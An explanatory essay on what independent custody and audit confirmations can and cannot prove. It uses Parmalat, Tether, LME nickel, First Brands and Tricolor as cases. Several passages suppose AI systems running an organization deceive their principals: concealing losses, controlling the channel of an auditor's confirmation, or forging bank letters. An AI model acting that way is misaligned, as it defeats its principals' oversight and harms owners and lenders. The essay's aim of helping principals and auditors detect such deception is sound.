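# What independent custody proves and what it cannot show about an organization

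## What is independent custody, and what does a custodian's report say?

Independent custody means that someone other than an organization's managers holds its assets and reports on them. This custodian is usually a bank, but a depositary can do the same work for an investment fund, and a warehouse can do it for goods. Mutual funds, pension plans, insurers and charitable foundations all keep assets this way because a manager who both holds the money and writes the accounts can spend the money and still report having it.

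An organization's principals are the people it is supposed to act for, such as its owners, its donors, or the citizens of a state. A custodian's report gives them good evidence that certain assets exist and of where they are. They learn much less from it about who else has a claim on those assets, what the organization owes or has privately promised, and whether it got and spent its money as they wished. Auditors have long worked around this gap. The gap matters more when AI systems run the organization, because the custodian's report may then be one of the few documents about it that those systems did not write.

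### What a custodian does

Banks that offer custody mostly settle trades, keep securities and cash safe, and report on what they hold, according to *Custody Services* (2002), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks. By 2002, the vast majority of securities in custody existed only as entries on the books of central depositories. A bank therefore "holds" a bond by having a position at a depository and a matching entry for its customer on its own books. The handbook calls for banks to compare the two records each day a position changes, and in full at least once a month.

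The custodian is the customer's agent and acts on the customer's instructions, which limits what custody can do. If the customer is a company, its managers give those instructions. If they report bonds that the custodian does not hold, the custodian's records will contradict them. But they can still order the custodian to sell the bonds and pay the proceeds to a supplier. The custodian will check that the order is properly documented and that the account has the bonds to deliver. It is not responsible for checking whether the company's principals wanted the purchase.

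US securities law uses the word "custody" more widely. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule for investment advisers, *§ 275.206(4)–2* (2011), an adviser has custody of client money if it holds the money or has any authority to get possession of it, such as a power to withdraw it from the client's bank account. An adviser with custody must generally keep the assets with a "qualified custodian", usually a bank or a broker.

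The scope of that obligation is still in dispute. In October 2026 the SEC proposed changes meant to let advisers trade client assets at their own discretion without triggering the heavier custody requirements, as Shaw (2026) reported in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*. The proposal, which still had to go through public comment, would also let advisers act as custodians of their clients' crypto assets in limited circumstances, an arrangement it calls "self-custody". *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) reports that the SEC proposed this because qualified custodians may take many months to support a new crypto asset. Self-custody is not independent custody, since the manager holds the assets.

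How separate does the holder have to be? The 2011 rule contains a usable test, written for a custodian that belongs to the same corporate group as the adviser. The SEC presumes that such a custodian is not independent unless it meets four conditions:

- the adviser's creditors have no claim on the client assets;
- the adviser's staff have no access to the assets and no power to direct them to others for the adviser's benefit;
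- the staff on each side who can reach the assets do not answer to a common supervisor;
- the adviser's staff hold no position with the custodian and share no premises with it.

### Segregation of duties

Custody is one part of segregation of duties, the practice of giving the steps of a transaction to different parties. One party authorizes the transaction, another holds the asset, another records what happened, and another reconciles the record by comparing it with what the holder actually has. Public bodies list these duties slightly differently. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, its rulebook for federal managers, separates authority, custody and accounting. The State of Arizona's *General Internal Controls* (2015) lists custody and authorization first among incompatible duties, under the general rule that no one person should control all parts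 of a transaction. The OCC is especially firm about reconciling and wants banks to make sure that whoever certifies that the books balance cannot also move assets out of the depository.

Suppose a manager wants to report $4 million of bonds that the company never bought. If the manager keeps both the ledger and the vault, one false ledger entry is enough. If a bank keeps the bonds, the false entry won't match the bank's count, and whoever reconciles the two will see the difference. To hide it, the manager would have to corrupt the bank or the reconciler, or forge the bank's report. Reconciliation can also reveal theft at the bank, because a clerk who steals bonds leaves the bank's count short of the company's ledger.

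The GAO concedes that segregating duties reduces the risk of managers overriding the controls but "cannot absolutely prevent it", because two or more people may collude. For organizations too small to split the work, the Washington State Auditor's Office's *How to segregate duties to help comply with federal grant rules* (2026) recommends monitoring instead, in which a knowledgeable person periodically traces the key figures in some of the finished reports back to their supporting documents. The same guide applies segregation to writing reports as well as handling cash, and says that one person should prepare a report to a grant-giving agency and a second should review and file it.

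Even with an honest custodian, independent custody can only verify things that somebody holds, and a debt is not something a custodian can hold for the organization that owes it. The only other party sure to have a record of the debt is the creditor, and reconciling the ledger with the bank's count won't reveal who the creditor is.

### What the report contains

The SEC rule requires an adviser to have a reasonable basis for believing that the custodian sends each client a statement at least once a quarter. The statement lists the amount of each security and of money in the account at the end of the period, and every transaction during it. The requirement is still in force, and the SEC's *Rule 206(4)-2 (2025) Supporting Statement* (2025) adds that the statements go directly to the clients. The adviser must urge clients to compare the custodian's statements with any that the adviser sends.

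A custodian's statement combines two records. The balance record lists each item the custodian holds on a given date, with the quantity and the name on the account. The transaction record lists each movement, with the payee, amount and time. Two companies can have identical balance records on December 31 but quite different transaction records for the preceding year. The contract determines how much of each record the customer sees. The OCC found that some customers took only quarterly reports, while others had real-time access online.

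Many custodians also report a value for what they hold. The custodian knows how many bonds are in the account because it keeps the account, but the price comes from a market or, where there is no market, from an estimate. *COBS 16A.5 Statements of client financial instruments or client funds*, a rule of the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires a firm that has no market price for an asset to give an estimated value and warn the client that the missing price probably means the asset is hard to sell.

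The usual form has no field for some matters, such as what the organization owes to others. A custodian sees the accounts it keeps, and an unpaid supplier or a lender at another bank does not appear in them. Other people's claims on the assets are a partial exception, since the FCA also requires a clear indication of any asset whose ownership is affected by something like a security interest, which is a creditor's claim on the asset. A report can therefore include a pledge, but only if the custodian knows about it.

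A custodian's report also includes little about purpose. The transaction record shows that $200,000 went to a certain firm on a certain day, but any description of what the payment was for normally comes from the company that ordered it. The record of a deposit likewise shows the sender and the amount, but not what the company did to earn the money. The closest thing to a field for purpose is in the log that the OCC wants banks to keep for physical vaults, which records the reason for each withdrawal, such as a sale or a bond reaching maturity.

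People do mistake a report on assets for a report on the whole organization. After turmoil in the crypto markets, some trading platforms published "proof of reserves" reports to reassure their customers, and some were promoted as equal to an audit or even more precise. SEC staff wrote in *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution With Alternatives* that such a report does not give investors "the whole story about the entity's liabilities".

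### The auditor's separate claims

Auditors have a vocabulary for this problem. When managers present accounts they make several distinct claims at once, and the auditor needs evidence for each. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for audits of US public companies, sorts the claims into categories. The ones that matter most here are these:

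- **Existence:** a reported asset is really there on the reporting date.
- **Occurrence:** a recorded transaction really happened during the period.
- **Rights:** the organization owns or controls the asset, with any claims of others disclosed.
- **Completeness:** nothing that should be reported, debts above all, has been left out.
- **Valuation:** the amounts are appropriate.

(The PCAOB treats existence and occurrence as one category and has a further one for presentation and disclosure, which takes in part of what "rights" covers in this list.)

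Suppose an auditor goes to a warehouse and counts 500 drums of olive oil, the number in the company's accounts. The count shows that the drums exist. Even if repeated, it would not show whether the company has paid for them or is storing them for a neighbour, what the oil would sell for, or whether last month's recorded sale of 80 other drums took place.

Testing for completeness also differs from testing for existence in the direction of the search. To test existence, the auditor starts from a line in the accounts and looks for the item it records. To test completeness, the auditor starts outside the accounts and looks for items that should be recorded in them but aren't, with no list of what is missing. The PCAOB's definition of relevance reflects this difference, since relevance depends partly on whether a procedure tests for overstatement or understatement. Counting assets is a good way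 to catch a company that overstates what it owns, but hidden debts understate what it owes.

Evidence helps to decide between two possibilities only if it is more likely to turn up under one than under the other. If the bank would send the same report whether or not the company has a secret debt, receiving the report doesn't change the odds that the debt exists. Having an outside custodian may lower those odds a little, because a company with much to hide might avoid using one. But that is a guess about the company's character, and the figures in the report don't strengthen it.

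A custodian can be reliable even though its report has limits. The PCAOB requires evidence to be both reliable and relevant, and treats these as separate qualities. It considers evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outside source than from inside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else. This is why auditors value a confirmation, which is a reply that an outside party sends straight to them. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2023) describes a confirmation as evidence about "one or more" of the claims in a company's financial statements. A bank's letter about a cash balance can be very reliable and still be irrelevant to a loan from another lender.

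### AI-run organizations and drift

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions and write most of the reports, though it may well have human owners, a human board and some human staff. In an AI-run purchasing company, for example, AI agents would choose suppliers, negotiate prices, pay invoices, keep the ledger and draft the annual letter to the owners. Drift is any movement of such an organization's conduct away from what its principals want, whether deliberate or not. An AI system that conceals a loss has drifted, and so has one that takes an instruction to cut costs too literally and buys parts the owners would have rejected as unsafe.

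The rules on segregation of duties assume several people with separate interests. In a footnote, the GAO says that where an agency relies on AI to inform or execute decisions, management designs controls over the data and its processing. This requires a management that is separate from the AI. In an AI-run organization, the same system may authorize a purchase, record it and reconcile the books, even if the organization chart assigns those duties separately. Dividing them among copies of one model may help less than dividing them among people, since the copies could make the same mistake for the same reason. Holding the assets is the easiest duty for principals to put beyond the organization's reach, by having a bank do it.

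### A constructed example

Suppose that a group of principals gives $10 million to an AI-run purchasing company, which keeps its money and securities with an independent bank. A year later the bank sends a balance record directly to the principals:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Account name | The purchasing company |
| Date | December 31 |
| Cash | $6 million |
| Government bonds | $4 million |

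The bank has counted correctly and reported honestly, on a form with no field for other people's claims. At least four histories fit what it sent:

- **History A.** All is in order. The company followed its instructions and its income covered its costs. It owns the cash and the bonds outright and owes nothing.
- **History B.** The company has pledged the bonds as security for another firm's debt. They are still in its account.
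- **History C.** The company owes $3 million under a side letter, a written promise that changes the terms of a deal and that the company kept out of its official records.
- **History D.** The company earned $2 million by means that its principals had forbidden, and spent $2 million on something they never wanted.

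## How strongly does custody prove that assets exist?

All four histories of the purchasing company are based on the assumption that the bank's report is true and the account held $6 million in cash and $4 million in bonds. That assumption is usually safe, but not if the company could have written the report itself, chosen who answered for the bank, or arranged the account for the day of the check.

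### How a confirmation works

Auditors test the assumption with a confirmation. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets out the procedure for audits of US public companies, and most of the steps serve to keep the company out of the exchange:

1. The auditor decides which accounts to ask about. For cash, this choice has to reflect how the company manages its money and what its arrangements with outside parties amount to in substance.
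2. The auditor decides whom to ask. This should be someone who knows the balance. If the auditor is aware of anything that might bias this person, such as pressure to give a false answer, the auditor has to consider it.
3. The auditor sends the request directly to the bank.
4. Someone at the bank looks up the account and replies in writing, directly to the auditor.
5. The auditor looks for signs that somebody intercepted or altered the reply. It may have come from a different address, for example, or lack a signature, or include no trace of the original request.

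If the bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask the bank for it again. An answer that is only spoken doesn't count as a reply. An auditor who can't get a reliable reply has to find other evidence, for instance by viewing the account on the bank's secure website.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the request is worded. An auditor can state the balance and ask the bank to agree, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB notes that the blank form may give more reliable evidence, though fewer recipients answer it. Auditors can also send a "negative" request, which asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Silence might mean that the balance is right or that nobody opened the letter, and the PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own.

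Paper letters are now a small part of this process. Many US banks, and a growing number abroad, answer auditors only through an electronic intermediary, according to the SEC notice that set out the PCAOB's reasons for the new standard. Auditors who use an intermediary must check its safeguards against interception and find out whether the company could override them, perhaps because it owns part of the intermediary or has a contract with it. If the company could, the auditor must not use that intermediary.

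Auditors sometimes get these steps wrong. The same notice mentions continued problems in PCAOB inspections, and enforcement actions against auditors who failed to keep control of the process. Auditors would have more ways to lose control at an AI-run organization, since one system might run the company's mailbox, keep its list of bank contacts and answer the auditor's questions. If an auditor copies the bank's email address from that list, the company chooses who replies.

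### What US auditors have to confirm

US auditors have had to confirm receivables, the amounts that customers owe a company, since 1939. The rule was a response to the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, whose auditors had missed invented inventories and receivables. The PCAOB did not require auditors to confirm cash until it adopted AS 2310, although many of the larger audit firms already recommended or required this.

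The new requirement applies to audits for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The auditor must get evidence of cash held by third parties either through the confirmation procedure or by directly accessing information maintained by a knowledgeable outside source.

The PCAOB is much less strict about what else the auditor asks the bank. Depending on the assessed risk, the auditor "should consider" asking about other financial relationships, such as credit lines, other debts, guarantees, and compensating balances (deposits that a borrower agrees to keep with its lender). An auditor who judges the risk to be low can therefore confirm a $6 million balance without asking the same bank whether it has lent the company $5 million.

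A different body, the American Institute of CPAs, sets audit standards for private companies, charities, and state and local governments. On May 14, 2026, the AICPA (2026) approved its own requirement that auditors confirm cash held by third parties "unless certain conditions exist", and it issued the standard in July as SAS No. 150. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations*, auditors can also satisfy the requirement by directly accessing an outside source's records. The standard takes effect for periods ending on or after December 15, 2028, but auditors may adopt it early. Until then, the principals of a privately owned AI-run company would do well to ask for confirmation of its cash themselves.

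### How much a reply should change the odds

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a confirmation. It is the chance of getting the confirmation if the assets are there, divided by the chance of getting it if they are missing.

Suppose there is a 5% chance, before any reply arrives, that a company's assets are missing. Among 1,000 such companies, 950 have their assets and 50 don't. Assume that a company with its assets always gets a confirmation.

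If the bank controls the reply, a false confirmation is unlikely. Suppose it happens in 2% of cases where the assets are missing, and that companies with their assets always get a confirmation. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.02, or 50. If 50 of 1,000 companies lack their assets, the 950 others and one of the 50 get confirmations. The chance that a company with a confirmation lacks the assets is therefore 1 in 951, or about 0.1%.

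If the organization controls the reply, it can usually produce a confirmation whether or not the assets exist. If companies without assets succeed 80% of the time, 40 of the 50 get a confirmation, and 40 of the 990 confirmations, about 4%, are false. The auditor's doubt has fallen only from 5% to about 4%.

The letter in the auditor's file might look the same in both cases. All that differs is who could have written it.

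In practice, auditors won't always know who controlled the reply. Suppose that, when assets are missing, there is one chance in ten that the organization has got control of the channel:

| Who controls the reply | Chance of a false confirmation if the assets are missing | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the assets are missing after a confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 2% | 50 | 0.1% |
| The bank, with one chance in ten that it is really the organization | 9.8% | 10 | 0.5% |
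| The organization | 80% | 1.25 | 4% |

These percentages are illustrative. In the middle row, the organization's control of the channel accounts for about four-fifths of the false confirmations, so an auditor gains more by securing the channel than by looking for a more careful bank. Collecting more replies through a channel that might be compromised doesn't help much, because an organization that can forge one letter can probably forge several.

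The doubt that remains after a reply also depends on how much there was before it. If other signs have already raised the doubt to 30%, a reply controlled by the bank still lowers it to below 1%, but a reply controlled by the organization lowers it only to about 26%.

### A forged letter

The Italian dairy company Parmalat reported that its Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, held €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. Bonlat's auditors had a letter that appeared to confirm this. The account did not exist and the letter was forged, according to the complaint summarized in the SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A.*

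According to the American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal*, the letter was on Bank of America stationery and listed three accounts, the largest with $3.54 billion in securities. It carried the name of a real employee at the office that was supposed to have received the auditors' request. She said she never signed it, and the bank said it never received a request. The auditors, from Grant Thornton, had reportedly prepared a request, but it was unclear whether they mailed it themselves or let the Parmalat subsidiary mail it. If the subsidiary mailed the request, the letter belonged in the bottom row of the table from the start.

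Parmalat's forgery took little skill. According to Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures*, its finance chief testified that the company picked Bank of America at random and made up the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer. An AI system that already writes a company's letters could do the same work faster. A letter's appearance is therefore poor evidence that a bank wrote it.

By 2001, well before Parmalat collapsed, some investors had noticed that it kept selling large amounts of debt while reporting a large and growing pile of cash, according to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*. When they asked why, Parmalat replied that it held cash "for several reasons" and that most of it was in high-quality investments. This reply was weak evidence that the cash existed, because the company would have said the same thing if it didn't.

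In December 2003, nine months after the forged letter, the auditors asked Bank of America about the account under pressure from the Italian securities regulator. According to Parmalat, as reported in CFO's *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*, the bank replied the same day that it had no account in Bonlat's name.

A bank's denial that an account exists is strong evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a bank wrongly denies a real account 1% of the time and correctly denies a nonexistent one 98% of the time. If there was a 5% chance that the account didn't exist, a single denial raises it to about 84%.

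Storelli reports testimony from Parmalat executives that two senior people at the Italian audit firm knew the company's true condition and helped with the scheme. Grant Thornton said Parmalat had deceived it, and courts were still considering the matter when Storelli wrote in 2005. If the testimony was right, stricter rules for auditors' mail would not have helped, because the people applying them were part of the scheme. Principals can reduce this risk by having the custodian report to them as well as to the auditor.

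### Holders that take the organization's orders

A reply from the real holder of the money can still be weak evidence, because the holder may depend on the organization. Two examples involve Tether, a company that issues a digital token it promised to back one for one with dollars. Tether has the same owners and managers as Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange.

In March 2017 Wells Fargo stopped clearing payments for the two firms, and Tether went about six months without a bank account of its own. The New York Attorney General found that Tether kept up to $61.5 million in a trust account at the Bank of Montreal during that time, according to ACAMS's *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey*. The trustee was Tether's general counsel.

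Nothing in the findings suggests that money was missing from this account. An auditor who wanted to confirm the balance could have asked the bank, which knew it and had little reason to misstate it. The trustee also knew the balance but worked for Tether, so a letter from the trustee would in effect have come from the company. A "trustee" sounds independent, but an auditor has to check whether that is so. It is safer to ask the bank directly, using contact details that came from neither the trustee nor the company.

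The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* describes more troubling dealings between Tether and a payment processor in Panama. Tether settled the case in 2021 without admitting or denying the findings. It had no written agreement with the processor and did not get all of the account statements. Instead, it kept its own ledger of what it believed the processor held. By July 2018 Tether and Bitfinex had more than $1 billion there, even though media had reported in April that authorities had seized about $371 million of the processor's funds.

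In November 2018 Tether sent $625 million from its reserves to Bitfinex, which was short of cash. To offset this, Bitfinex told the processor to record a transfer of $625 million from Bitfinex to Tether. By then, the CFTC found, the money at the processor was at least encumbered and more likely "wholly unavailable". If an auditor had asked the processor for Tether's balance that month, a genuine and signed reply might have included the $625 million. The ledger entry would have been real, but Tether could not have spent the money. Bitfinex discovered the trouble by trying to make withdrawals and failing. (The two firms later wrote the transfer up as a loan, which Tether says Bitfinex's parent company repaid in full in January 2021.)

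The same weakness exists at an ordinary bank if an employee is willing to confirm a false balance for a customer. Even if the auditor sends the request properly to the right bank, the likelihood ratio drops towards 1 because the person who answers is helping the organization. An auditor who suspects fraud should therefore choose carefully who at the bank responds. The PCAOB gives the example of directing a request to a specific party within an organization. Someone at the bank's head office who has never dealt with the customer would be a better choice than the branch manager who handles the account. Direct access to the bank's records is better still, because the dishonest employee would then have to falsify those records and not just a letter. A custodian that ran on the same AI model as its customer would raise a similar worry that it might favor the customer.

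### Sealed bags

Custody is weaker evidence for goods than for cash. A bank balance is money that the bank owes its customer, so a bank that confirms the balance is admitting its own debt. A warehouse that confirms 54 tonnes of nickel is describing what it believes is in some bags, and it can be wrong even if it is independent and honest.

This happened in Rotterdam. The London Metal Exchange (LME) licenses warehouses to store metal, and its traders buy and sell warrants, which are documents of title to particular lots. In March 2023 the LME's *Invalidation of Nine Nickel Warrants and Asian Hours Nickel Trading Postponement* (2023) announced that the metal behind nine warrants did not meet the contract specifications. The warrants covered 54 tonnes, and Reuters' *Nickel that failed LME standards was found in Access World warehouses* (2023) cited people with knowledge of the matter who said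 that the bags contained stones.

Fastmarkets' *Access World and the non-nickel stones* reports that the supposed nickel was worth over $1.2 million and had been on warrant since the start of 2022. For about a year, the warehouse's records listed nickel that wasn't there. According to *LME rocked by new nickel scandal after finding bags of stones*, the LME learned of the problem after bags had left the warehouse's custody and were reported to contain stones.

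The custodian had already had at least two chances to find the stones. The LME requires warehouses to weigh all metal before they put it on warrant, and the weight of these bags helped reveal the stones. It also requires a yearly audit of the stock, and *The return of the London Metal Exchange's nickel curse* (Home, 2023) points out that bags of stones should not have passed that either.

The LME first said it had no reason to think that other warehouses were affected, particularly because the mandatory weighing would have revealed any such irregularity. This was weak evidence, since the same weighing rule had applied to the Rotterdam bags and failed. Much better evidence came six days later, when the London Metal Exchange's *Completion of Nickel Warrant Checks and Confirmation of Asian Hours Nickel Trading* (2023) reported that warehouses had inspected every lot of bagged nickel on warrant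 and found no further cases. The warehouse operators did most of these checks on stock in their own warehouses, so the checks weren't fully independent, but the LME's inspectors also tested samples on site.

Nine of the 6,337 nickel warrants at the time were bad, so the inspection suggests an error rate of 0.14% for these custodians. That happens to be close to the 0.1% in the worked example. But this market has licensed warehouses and compulsory weighing, so there is no reason to expect the same rate from an ordinary warehouse that takes in sealed boxes and counts them.

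An auditor can check the warehouse's claims by opening some of the containers at random, which is much better at detecting large frauds than small ones. If half the bags in a warehouse contain stones, an auditor who opens ten will almost certainly find some. But inspecting 100 of the LME's 6,337 lots would have given only about a 13% chance of finding any of the nine bad ones. Sampling is usually good enough for principals who want to know whether most of their assets exist.

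### Money that arrives for the check

Finally, an organization that knows the date of the check can get a misleading confirmation without forgery or help from the holder.

In the summer of 2017, rumours spread online that Tether's token was not holding its value against the dollar. Tether and Bitfinex hired the accounting firm Friedman LLP to verify Tether's cash as of the evening of September 15, 2017. The CFTC found that Tether had picked the date and that its principals knew it in advance. On that day Tether opened a new bank account in its own name, and Bitfinex moved $382,064,782 into it.

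At least 442,481,760 tokens were in circulation. Together, the two accounts could just about cover them that evening. The trust account had never held more than $61.5 million, so the day before, that account alone would have covered less than 14% of the tokens.

The balance the accountants confirmed was real, but Tether's public claim that each token was always backed by dollars in its reserves was false. The New York Attorney General's office said that nobody reading Tether's statements would have understood that the $382 million had reached the account only "as of the very morning" of the check. Tether maintains that its reserves were always adequate but that some were in other accounts. The CFTC also describes the $382 million as reserve funds that had been held in Bitfinex's accounts, mixed with Bitfinex's own and its customers' money. The Attorney General did not accept that a claim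 on Bitfinex for money held this way counted as a reserve.

It took official investigations to establish all this. Tether and Bitfinex paid $18.5 million to settle with New York in February 2021, without admitting wrongdoing. The CFTC (2021) fined Tether $41 million that October. By its count, Tether's own accounts and the trust account together held fewer dollars than there were tokens in circulation on 573 of the 791 days between September 2, 2016 and November 1, 2018.

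Tether had enough in those accounts on 27.6% of the days, so it would have had a 27.6% chance of passing a surprise check on a random day. A company that always had the money would pass on any day. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore roughly 3.6, which is modest. Three passes on random days would give a ratio of about 48, nearly as strong as the good confirmation in the worked example. The days would have to be far apart, because a company that is short of money on Monday is likely to be short on Tuesday as well. If the company picks the day, it can pass whether or not it has the money for the rest of the year, so the ratio is close to 1.

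Proof-of-reserves reports can have this weakness too, if they cover a single date that the platform knows in advance.

Principals who receive the transaction record as well as the balance record don't need to guess which days to check. Tether's transaction record for September 15, the day the account opened, would have included a $382 million deposit from a sister company. Anyone who saw it would have wanted to know whether the money belonged to Tether, to Bitfinex or to Bitfinex's customers.

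## Can custody show who else has a claim on the assets?

A bank can hold money, as one did with Tether's $382 million, without establishing who owns it. Possession, ownership and freedom from other people's claims are separate facts about an asset. A family with a mortgage lives in its house and owns it, but the lender can force a sale if the family stops paying. A custodian knows first-hand that it holds an asset. It knows who owns the asset mainly from the name on the account, and knows about other claims only if it agreed to them or someone told it.

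### How a company pledges an asset without moving it

US law lets lenders take a claim on an asset without taking possession of it. Most business lenders need this option, because a company can't sell parts that its lender has locked up. The rules come mostly from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that the states enact with small variations.

To create a **filed lien**, the company signs a contract giving the lender a claim on assets such as its inventory and unpaid invoices. The lender then files a short notice in a public register under the company's name, and nobody has to tell the warehouse that holds the inventory. The notice warns other lenders and generally puts this lender ahead of anyone who files later. It doesn't have to state how much the company owes, and it can describe the collateral as broadly as "all assets".

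Lenders commonly take a claim on securities in an account through a control agreement, in which the custodian agrees to follow the lender's instructions without further consent from the company. The securities stay in the account under the company's name, and the lender may let the company go on trading them. If the custodian is itself the lender, it has control automatically and needs no such agreement, according to the text in *Article 8 Sections*, published by CALI, a legal education consortium. Paper certificates can also stay in the same vault, because a lender can take delivery of a certificate when the person who already has it acknowledges holding it for the lender, according to CALI's *Part V Perfecting an Article 9 Security Interest*.

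In a repurchase agreement, a company sells bonds to a lender and promises to buy them back later at a slightly higher price. The bonds move from the company's balance record to the lender's, although the lender has promised to return them. A company could exploit this by borrowing $4 million of bonds on December 30 and returning them on January 2. On December 31, its custodian would truthfully confirm that the bonds were in the company's account, and the company would have title to them. Only the transaction record would show that they were there for just three days.

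### When a custodian may keep quiet

A custodian that signs a control agreement knows about the pledge but may not have to disclose it. Under UCC section 8-106(g), as published by the New York State Senate, the custodian is "not required to confirm the existence of the agreement to another party" unless the account holder asks it to. The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 8-106* has the same wording.

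The company is the account holder here, so it decides whether outsiders have a right to an answer. The rule doesn't forbid the custodian to answer outsiders who have no such right, though a duty of confidentiality to the company might. British principals are somewhat better off where the FCA's rule on flagging known security interests applies.

The subsection also helps principals, because it bars a custodian from entering a control agreement without the account holder's consent. Somebody at the company must therefore have agreed to the pledge. Principals can tell the company to request a full answer from the custodian, and it would be a bad sign if the company refused. They could also have the company sign a standing request when it opens the account, telling the custodian to report any control agreement to them. A standing request would suit an AI-run company, where the system that agreed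 to the pledge might later be the one asked to authorize the inquiry.

Even a custodian that answers fully may not know of every lender with a claim. CALI's text lets one person hold control on behalf of another. Lender 1 could have the agreement with the bank and then acknowledge that it also holds control for Lender 2. The bank would know only about Lender 1. A good question to the bank therefore covers its own claims, any other claims it knows of, and the agreements it has signed.

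### One pool pledged to two lenders

Suppose a company's customers owe it $100 million on unpaid invoices. A lender typically advances less than the full amount, in case some customers don't pay. Say the lender advances $80 million. The company then pledges the same invoices to a second lender, which also advances $80 million, and perhaps to a third.

Assume that every customer pays in full, that the company has nothing else, and that the lenders rank in the order in which they filed:

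| | One lender | Two lenders | Three lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices that exist | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total lent | $80 million | $160 million | $240 million |
| Invoices behind each dollar lent | $1.25 | $0.63 | $0.42 |
| First lender recovers | $80 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Second lender recovers | | $20 million | $20 million |
| Third lender recovers | | | $0 |
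| Lenders' total loss | $0 | $60 million | $140 million |

Suppose two lenders each lend $80 million against the same $100 million of invoices, and each believes it has a cushion of $20 million. If the first lender ranks ahead of the second, the second loses three-quarters of its money even though every invoice is genuine and every customer pays. If the two rank equally, each recovers $50 million.

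Checking that the invoices exist doesn't reveal whether the company has pledged them more than once. An auditor could write to all the customers, and they would truthfully confirm that they owe $100 million. Their answer would be the same whether the invoices had been pledged once or three times, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If each lender hired its own auditor, every auditor would get this confirmation and all the lenders would be reassured.

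The lenders could find the problem by comparing their lists, even without checking every invoice. If 10% of the first lender's invoices are also on the second lender's list, checking a random 30 of them against that list gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one duplicate. But the lenders first have to know about each other and be willing to share information about a client.

### First Brands

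First Brands Group sold replacement car parts and reported about $5 billion a year in net sales. When it filed for bankruptcy on September 28, 2025, it declared $12 million in cash and over $9 billion in liabilities. Prosecutors have charged its founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward with defrauding its lenders from about 2018 to 2025. The indictment alleges that the company pledged some collateral two or three times, according to *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026).

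Some of this collateral was invoices that First Brands sold to financing firms, which immediately paid it part of the invoices' value. According to the indictment, its staff submitted invoices that were fake, inflated or already pledged elsewhere. Global Trade Review's *US prosecutors file criminal charges against First Brands founder* reports that third-party lenders now hold about $2.7 billion of receivables that the indictment calls "fake".

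The alleged scheme with inventory is closer to a custodian's work, because the goods were there to count:

1. First Brands' senior lenders had a claim on its inventory.
2. Companies that Patrick James owned borrowed from at least three other lenders to buy inventory from First Brands.
3. Those companies pledged the inventory to their own lenders and said that nobody else had a claim on it.
4. The senior lenders still had their claim, and the inventory was still on First Brands' balance sheet.

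If this is right, either group of lenders could have sent someone to count the brake pads, and the count would have matched. A search of the lien register might not have helped the senior lenders much either. Notices go under the name of whoever grants the pledge, so a search for "First Brands" need not turn up a pledge that one of James's other companies granted. (That borrowing also stayed off First Brands' books, which is a separate problem of unrecorded debt.)

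The alleged fraud at First Brands nearly came out in 2023, when a financing firm asked a junior employee for some invoices and the employee sent them directly. The firm's auditor found "huge" discrepancies between these invoices and what First Brands had previously reported. Patrick James allegedly responded by limiting emails from certain outside firms to an inner circle of executives, so that no junior employee would accidentally give a lender accurate information. An AI-run organization might not have such an employee, since one system could answer every lender.

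Two years later First Brands tried to refinance its debt but could not give prospective lenders the financial information they wanted. It went bankrupt, and Charles Moore took over as chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *First Brands New CEO Says Managers Admit Firm Faked Invoices* (2025) reports his testimony that within weeks he had found evidence that the company used the same assets to get loans from different lenders. In November 2025 the company sued its founder in the *Patrick James Adversary complaint* (2025).

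Most of this is still allegation, but part of it rests on admissions in court. Peter Brumbergs, a former executive, pleaded guilty in January 2026 and told the judge he had double-pledged collateral, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). Stephen Graham, the former finance chief, pleaded guilty in March, according to Transport Topics' *Ex‑First Brands CFO Pleads Guilty in Fraud Case*. Both are cooperating with prosecutors. Their pleas are good evidence that double pledging took place, but they don't establish that the brothers ordered it.

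The brothers have pleaded not guilty. Patrick James has blamed the bankruptcy on "predatory" practices by the lenders that provided the off-balance-sheet financing, according to Claims Journal. The lenders deny this. The brothers' trial should start in February 2027, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Former First Brands execs released from home confinement* (2026).

The $9 billion is the company's total liabilities. Prosecutors didn't say in their announcement how much of it depended on collateral that had also been promised to someone else.

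### Tricolor

Tricolor sold used cars to people with poor credit, lent them the money to buy the cars, and then borrowed against those loans. By August 2025 it had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion, according to the indictment summarized by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025).

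That is $1.57 of pledges for every dollar of real collateral. Double pledging explains only part of the missing $800 million, since prosecutors also allege that Tricolor altered its data to make nearly worthless loans look acceptable. The alleged conduct ran from about 2018 until Tricolor filed for bankruptcy on September 10, 2025, when it owed its largest lenders more than $900 million.

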